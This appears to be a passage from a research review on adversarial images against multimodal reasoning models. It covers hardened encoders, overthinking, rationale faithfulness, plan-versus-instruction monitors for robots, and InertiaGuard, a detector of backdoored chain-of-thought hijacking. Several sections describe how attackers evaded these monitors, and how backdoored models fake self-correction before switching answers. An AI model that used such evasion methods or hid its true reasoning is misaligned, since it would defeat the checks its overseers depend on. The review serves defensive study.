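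This comparison is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the two versions differ only in encoder hardening and the amount of reasoning varies within each version. Repeating the test 30 times evens out the randomness in the model's outputs, but it can't make up for having only 200 images.

The researchers also hardened several copies of the encoder using different budgets. The copies trained with a budget of 4 were more accurate on attacked images when the model hardly reasoned, but they then gained less from reasoning, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the hypothesis would predict. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already captured most of the improvement that reasoning could have brought. These copies were also less accurate on clean images, so damage from the training could also explain the smaller gain. All the copies that kept their accuracy on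 clean images did improve with more reasoning.

### Reasoning over another model's description

Another experiment used separate models for vision and reasoning. LLaVA, FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA each described the Attack-Bard images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked a label from each description without seeing the image. Claude used either little reasoning or up to 16,000 tokens of it.

One attacked image showed an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA described it as "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming", and from that description Claude chose "seashore" at both the lower and higher reasoning settings. FARE-LLaVA described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird that was possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird at the lower setting but the coot at the higher one.

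Across the dataset, extra reasoning did not help Claude when it worked from LLaVA's descriptions of attacked images. When the descriptions came from a hardened model, Claude was more accurate even at its low reasoning setting than o1 was with its longest reasoning. On these images, a strong reasoning model therefore did better with a weak model that described them correctly than a strong reasoning model did with its own vulnerable encoder. The comparison with o1 is rough because the prompts were different.

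The experiment shows clearly that reasoning can't recover what a description has left out. But the problem is less severe for a model that processes the image itself, because the image vectors contain much more information than one sentence. Unlike Claude, such a model can also check the vectors again for a more specific detail, such as whether the bird has webbed feet.

### Attacks that target the reasoning

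All the Attack-Bard images date from 2023 and target other models. They change what a picture seems to show, and nobody optimized them against a chain of thought. In McDonald and colleagues' study, the attacks with full access to the model targeted one-word answers or a fixed sentence. The tests in which the model generated its reasoning used only transferred images. No experiment in the study combined a hardened encoder, generated reasoning and an attacker who could compute gradients through both.

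Attackers can adapt to a model's reasoning. In the 2024 experiments, chain of thought protected models much better against an attack on the answer than against one that suppressed the rationale. The text-based "Think Less" attack had a similar aim. For their soft-token attack on text, Zaremba and colleagues optimized the vectors against sampled chains of thought followed by the wrong answer. An attacker could optimize an image's pixels in the same way. Newer transfer attacks can work without targeting the reasoning, since O-Attack worked about as well on GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort as with no reasoning.

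Many recent defences that work at answering time don't show whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to fool, because researchers tested them on CLIP classifiers, which choose a label without generating any reasoning. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports such a test against an attacker who didn't know about the defence. Malik tested a defence of this kind on multimodal language models. Randomly transforming each image before the model read it raised ordinary models' accuracy under attack from near zero to about that of hardened models. This gain may not last, because an attacker who knew about the transformations could search for an image that still fools the model after them.

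### When longer reasoning loses the picture

Even without an attack, longer reasoning can make a model less accurate about what it sees. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* compared eight multimodal reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. On five tests of perception, all eight made more errors about the image than the originals. The extra training could have caused this in ways other than lengthening the reasoning, so the researchers also varied the length of reasoning within individual models.

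Accuracy usually rose with the length of the reasoning at first and then fell. The best length was greater for mathematical problems with diagrams than for questions about what a picture contains. Removing the content of the reasoning also lowered accuracy. In one example, a model correctly answered a question about a grey wall after a normal amount of reasoning, but got it wrong when the researchers pushed it to reason for longer. Its attention had shifted from the image to the wording of the question. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the same problem as a reason to train models to adjust the length of their reasoning to each question.

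The hardened InternVL kept benefiting from thousands of tokens of reasoning on Attack-Bard, even though naming the object in an image is mostly a matter of perception and moderate reasoning might be expected to work best there too. The best length evidently depends on the model as well as the task.

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it, which *Thinking Past the Answer* calls harmful overthinking. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each line and made it answer. They counted a case as harmful if the model would have been right at some earlier point but was wrong at the end. This happened in 7.1% to 13.7% of cases across five models on MMStar, a broad test of visual questions. Reasoning raised overall accuracy on the same test by only 0.3 to 4.0 points over answering immediately.

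Some of these early right answers must have been lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random four times among four options and keeps its last guess will be right earlier and wrong at the end 43% of the time. But luck can't explain all of them, because they were more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where a lucky guess is more likely.

The researchers used another model to classify 4,842 of these failures. Most involved faulty logic or a new misreading of the image, while calculation errors were less common. In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then looked at one side of the wall again, misread it and changed its answer to five. An attacked image would presumably give a model more chances to make such mistakes, but all of these tests used unaltered images.

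Ending the reasoning early, once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, raised the share of harmful cases from 10.1% to 18.4% and lowered overall accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Some of the omitted reasoning would have corrected a mistake.

Zaremba and colleagues saw a related pattern under text attacks. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases with a typical amount of reasoning. Difficult cases may cause both long reasoning and failure, so this doesn't prove that the extra reasoning did harm. The researchers suspect that the models were stuck in unproductive loops, and warn that an attacker could deliberately cause such loops.

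## What the reasoning text reveals about an attack

Even when reasoning doesn't prevent a wrong answer, the text might help a user or an automatic check notice that someone altered the image. Wang and colleagues wrote in a 2024 study that the rationale "opens a window" on the reason for the error. Unlike an image classifier, which outputs only a label, a model with chain of thought also writes a description that a person can compare with the picture.

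Their main evidence is four examples from the ImageNet tests, in which the model had to name an animal.

| Attack | Photograph | What the model wrote | Answer | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Monkey | Black fur with white patches on the ears, face and chest | Giant panda | The model misread part of the monkey's colouring as white |
| Answer | Giant panda | A black and white photograph of a bison | Bison | The model took the panda's markings for a black-and-white picture |
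| Rationale | Monkey | A distinctive black patch on the forehead | Giant panda | The model misread the monkey's black forehead as a patch |
| Rationale | Bison | A black dog wearing a collar | Chow | The model took the bison's horn for a collar |

The researchers worked out these explanations while looking at the original photographs. In the last example, the model's text never mentions a horn, so the link between horn and collar is a guess. The rationale attack also pushes the text away from the original description in any direction, so the collar may be a by-product of the attack, unrelated to the wrong answer. The two examples under the answer attack are better evidence, because that attack targets only the answer and leaves the model to produce its own description.

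### Report or justification

There are two possible explanations for the bison text. The altered image may have made the panda's markings look like a black-and-white photograph, which led the model to answer "bison". In that case, the text describes the misperception that caused the error. Or the altered image may have made "bison" the likely answer from the start, and the model wrote a description to fit. The shaggy coat and long mane in the text would suit almost any bison, which is some reason to suspect the second explanation.

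To test whether the sentence about the photograph affected the answer, researchers could delete it, keep the altered image, and let the model continue. If the answer returned to "panda", the sentence mattered. If the model still answered "bison", the image was affecting the answer by another route. Wang and colleagues did not try this. The closest test is the swapping experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which showed that the rationale as a whole influences the answer but can't show which false statement changed it.

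Another approach is to change the picture. In *VFaith*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to edit the one detail on which an answer depends, so that a different option became correct. In one example, they replaced the statue of Christ the Redeemer above Rio de Janeiro with the Statue of Liberty. People checked the edited images. The models had to reason step by step before answering. When a model answered a question correctly before the edit but incorrectly after it, the researchers recorded whether it had repeated its old answer, and counted how often this happened. They also used 91 edited images to test whether models could identify the correct description of the changed detail.

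| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | New errors that repeat the old answer | Edited detail identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.0 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 75.6 | 87.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 37.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.3 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 46.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 67.3 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 37.4 |

Most answers followed the edit. When they didn't, the model usually gave its old answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute partly to memorized training data. But a model that missed the edit would also give its old answer, and the last column suggests that models often miss it. InternVL3-78B identified the edited detail better than most models but lost the most accuracy, so a model can identify a detail and still not use it.

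These edits are visible, and the study scored only the answers. Researchers would also have to score the rationales to learn whether they faithfully report what the model used. A rationale could be faithful if an edit changed both its description and the answer, but it must have left something out if only the answer changed.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two marked objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and added cues that should not affect the answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint naming one option, and others were in the image, such as a thicker box around one of the objects. For cases where a cue changed a correct answer to a wrong one, they had GPT-4.1 judge whether the model's reasoning mentioned the cue as a factor.

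Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned image cues less often than text cues. A model is even less likely to name an adversarial perturbation as the cause of its answer, because perturbations are usually too faint to describe, unlike a thick box. At best, its text will include the misperception that the perturbation caused.

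The study also found what Balasubramanian and colleagues call inconsistent reasoning. In one example, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. They suggest that such contradictions could be a warning sign when the model doesn't mention what actually influenced its answer.

Checking whether the rationale contradicts the answer would catch an adversarial image only if the attack changed the answer but left the rationale correct. In the 2024 experiments, most successful attacks on the answer changed the rationale too. The bison rationale, for example, is wrong from its first sentence but agrees with the model's answer. Someone who relies on the model to sort thousands of pictures can't spot the mistake so easily as a user who has the photograph, and even a user who sees it can't conclude from the mistake alone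 that the image was tampered with.

Outsiders may not have a model's full reasoning text to check. Balasubramanian and colleagues got only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning from OpenAI, and they had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning into its answer.

### Flagging a missing rationale

An obvious sign of the stop-reasoning attack is a missing rationale, but Wang and colleagues found that checking for missing rationales raised too many false alarms. They don't report the false-alarm rate.

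Checking for missing reasoning would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare and the model skips its reasoning on even a moderate share of clean images. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial. MiniGPT4 still reasoned on about 5% of A-OKVQA questions under the attack, so the check might catch 95 of the 100. If the model also skipped its reasoning on 10% of clean images, the check would flag 9,990 of those, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged images would be adversarial.

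The check should work better on a model that reliably writes out its reasoning, such as Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, than on one like InternVL3, which sometimes skips its reasoning even without an attack.

An attacker who knows about the check can switch to the answer attack, which leaves a rationale in place. The check would still have some value, because the answer attack was less effective against chain of thought on every model in the 2024 study.

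### Comparing a robot's plan with its instruction

A check can compare a robot's written plan with the user's instruction and with the robot's movements. Trinh and colleagues tested such a check on DeepThinkVLA in their July 2026 study. Half of the check's weight goes to whether the plan names the same object as the instruction, and the rest goes to the direction of movement, the state of the gripper, and whether the plan is well-formed text.

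The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the check rates a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| What the attacker or noise altered | AUC |
|---|---|
| Plan text: object names swapped | 0.996 |
| Plan text: names swapped, then the correct name added back | 0.493 |
| Plan text: as above, with the directions also made to match the movement | 0.259 |
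| Camera image: FGSM, five budgets | 0.551–0.692 |
| Camera image: random noise, two levels | 0.463–0.625 |

In live runs, the check flagged 98.9% of plans with swapped names and 6.3% of clean ones. When the attacker also put the correct object's name back into the false plan, the check flagged only 5.5%, although the robot's success rate fell by about as much as before. The check had relied almost entirely on comparing object names, so an attacker had to defeat only that comparison.

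Those attackers edited the plan directly. When the images were altered instead, the check did poorly even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. Trinh and colleagues explain that the plan and the movement both depend on the same altered image vectors, so they go wrong together. If an altered image makes a bowl appear too far to the left, the robot may plan to move left and then do so. The run passes the check because the plan and the movement agree.

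This explains why comparing a plan with a movement can fail. But the part of the check that worked compares the plan with the instruction, which the image attack doesn't change. If the altered images had made the plan name the wrong object, that part should have detected the mismatch. Most plans probably still named the right object. Plans written under the FGSM attack were close in meaning to the clean plans, with similarity scores of 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1.

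Results from TRAP, the printed-patch attack, support this interpretation because its patches make the plan itself point to a different object. Huang and colleagues built a separate check for each kind of plan. For InstructVLA, a small text model measures how similar the written subtask is to the instruction. For GraspVLA and MolmoAct, an object detector finds the requested object, and the check compares its location with the planned box or path. These checks rejected 87% to 93% of attacked runs and accepted 77% to 87% of normal ones. GPT-5 did better on written subtasks, rejecting every attack and accepting about 95% of normal runs, but it was much slower.

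Rejecting 13% to 23% of normal runs would make a robot frustrating to use. Huang and colleagues also don't report testing the checks against an attacker who knows about them. Such an attacker might aim the patch at the object detector too, or leave the plan correct and change only the movement, which Feng and colleagues did with InstructVLA.

Trinh and colleagues also tried adding a measure of how unusual the robot's movements were for the task. Under PGD-10, their text check alone flagged 4.2% of attacked runs and 3.7% of clean ones. Weighting text and movement equally raised these rates to 27.7% and 8.5%. The paper stresses that no combination of the two raised the robot's success rate, but none could have, because the robot stopped whenever the monitor flagged a run and a stopped run counted as a failure. Stopping may still be what the user wants, for example when the robot is about to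 pick up a knife.

The researchers then let the attacker optimize the image to keep the robot's movements looking normal. The combined monitor's AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.669 on one set of tasks and from 0.903 to 0.790 on another. The robot also completed fewer tasks than under the ordinary attack, so evading the monitor didn't weaken the attack.

### A detector for planted backdoors

The most accurate detector of corrupted visual reasoning targets a different threat, backdoors planted during training. A trigger in the image, such as a small logo, makes the model switch to the attacker's answer. The model may reason correctly at first, then write something like "wait, let me think" before switching, which can look the same as genuine self-correction.

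In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that when a model genuinely revises its answer, it usually spreads probability across several possible next words. A backdoored model can abandon a confident answer while assigning near-certain probability to the words it writes.

Their detector, InertiaGuard, interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and asks for an answer. This gives p_i, the model's probabilities for the options after sentence i. For the stretch of text between sentences i and j, the detector calculates

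$$BI(i,j) = \sum_{t} H_t - \mathrm{KL}(p_j, p_i)$$

H_t is the entropy of the model's choice at token t, summed over every token in the stretch. The KL term measures how far the model's leaning has shifted. A low overall value means that the leaning shifted a lot with little uncertainty in the token choices.

Suppose a model gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, and a few sentences later the probabilities have switched. The KL term is about 1.76, as in the earlier example, and is subtracted from the sum of the entropies in between. If that sum is 5, the result is 3.24, which would be unremarkable. If it is 0.5, the result is −1.26, which is suspicious.

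Negative values should not occur in an idealized model that always picks its most likely token and whose current leaning is the average of its leanings after each possible next sentence. If such a model had a 90% probability of writing a sentence, that sentence could shift its leaning by at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers set the alarm threshold using 50 clean outputs.

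Ordinary arithmetic can also change the answer a model favors without much uncertainty. To avoid flagging arithmetic as an attack, the detector replaces the image with a black frame and considers only stretches of text where this strongly changes the prediction for at least one token. It then uses the lowest value among these stretches as the score for the whole output.

Zhang and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They compared InertiaGuard with two language models that judged whether the reasoning supported the answer. The table gives the average share of successful attacks each method caught, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of clean outputs. The judges' averages are recomputed from the published results.

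| Method | A-OKVQA and ScienceQA | MathVista and MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the question and reasoning | 56% | 10% |
| Judge with the image as well | 91% | 35% |
| InertiaGuard | 97% | 90% |

InertiaGuard's average AUC was 0.993 on the first pair of tests and 0.979 on the second pair, which the researchers count as outside the attack's domain. The judges' results also matter for human readers, because judges who read the reasoning without the picture caught just over half of the attacks at best, and seeing the picture helped considerably.

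Zhang and colleagues also tried five ways of evading InertiaGuard on A-OKVQA. The most effective one spread the change in the reasoning over several small shifts, which lowered the detector's AUC to 0.856. InertiaGuard still caught 78% of those attacks.

None of these results shows that InertiaGuard would detect a perturbed image on an untampered model. The method looks for a shift in the answer the model favours as it reasons, and an adversarial image may not cause one. If the model already favours "bison" before it writes a word, it can keep favouring that answer to the end. A stop-reasoning attack removes the sentences that InertiaGuard would examine. One of the backdoor triggers was an invisible change to the image, and InertiaGuard detected it almost perfectly, but the sudden shift came from the tampered training. InertiaGuard might detect a perturbation that causes such a shift partway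 through the reasoning, but nobody has reported testing this.

### Detectors tested on perturbed images

Other detectors look for signs of tampering in how a model represents the image, not in its reasoning. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use a CLIP-style model to measure how similar an image is to each of a fixed set of general text prompts. A perturbation that changes the model's label may also disturb the pattern of similarities to the other prompts. Their detector summarizes that pattern in 43 numbers, including how much it shifts when the image is slightly moved or blurred, and a small neural network uses those numbers to classify the image.

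The detector's AUC ranged from 0.91 to almost 1 when it had trained on the same kind of attack. A detector trained only on PGD images scored at least 0.90 on four other kinds of attack. When attackers also took the detector into account, its average AUC fell to 0.793 on one set of images and 0.838 on another. That was still better than four older methods, which averaged 0.648 to 0.752 under the same conditions.

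The attacks in this study targeted CLIP's choice of label, not a model that answers questions in sentences. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also describe an earlier method, PIP, that works on larger vision-language models. PIP involves giving the model an irrelevant question about the image and examining the resulting attention pattern. Neither method uses the rationale, so both could in principle flag an image even when the model skips its reasoning or writes a false description that fits its answer.
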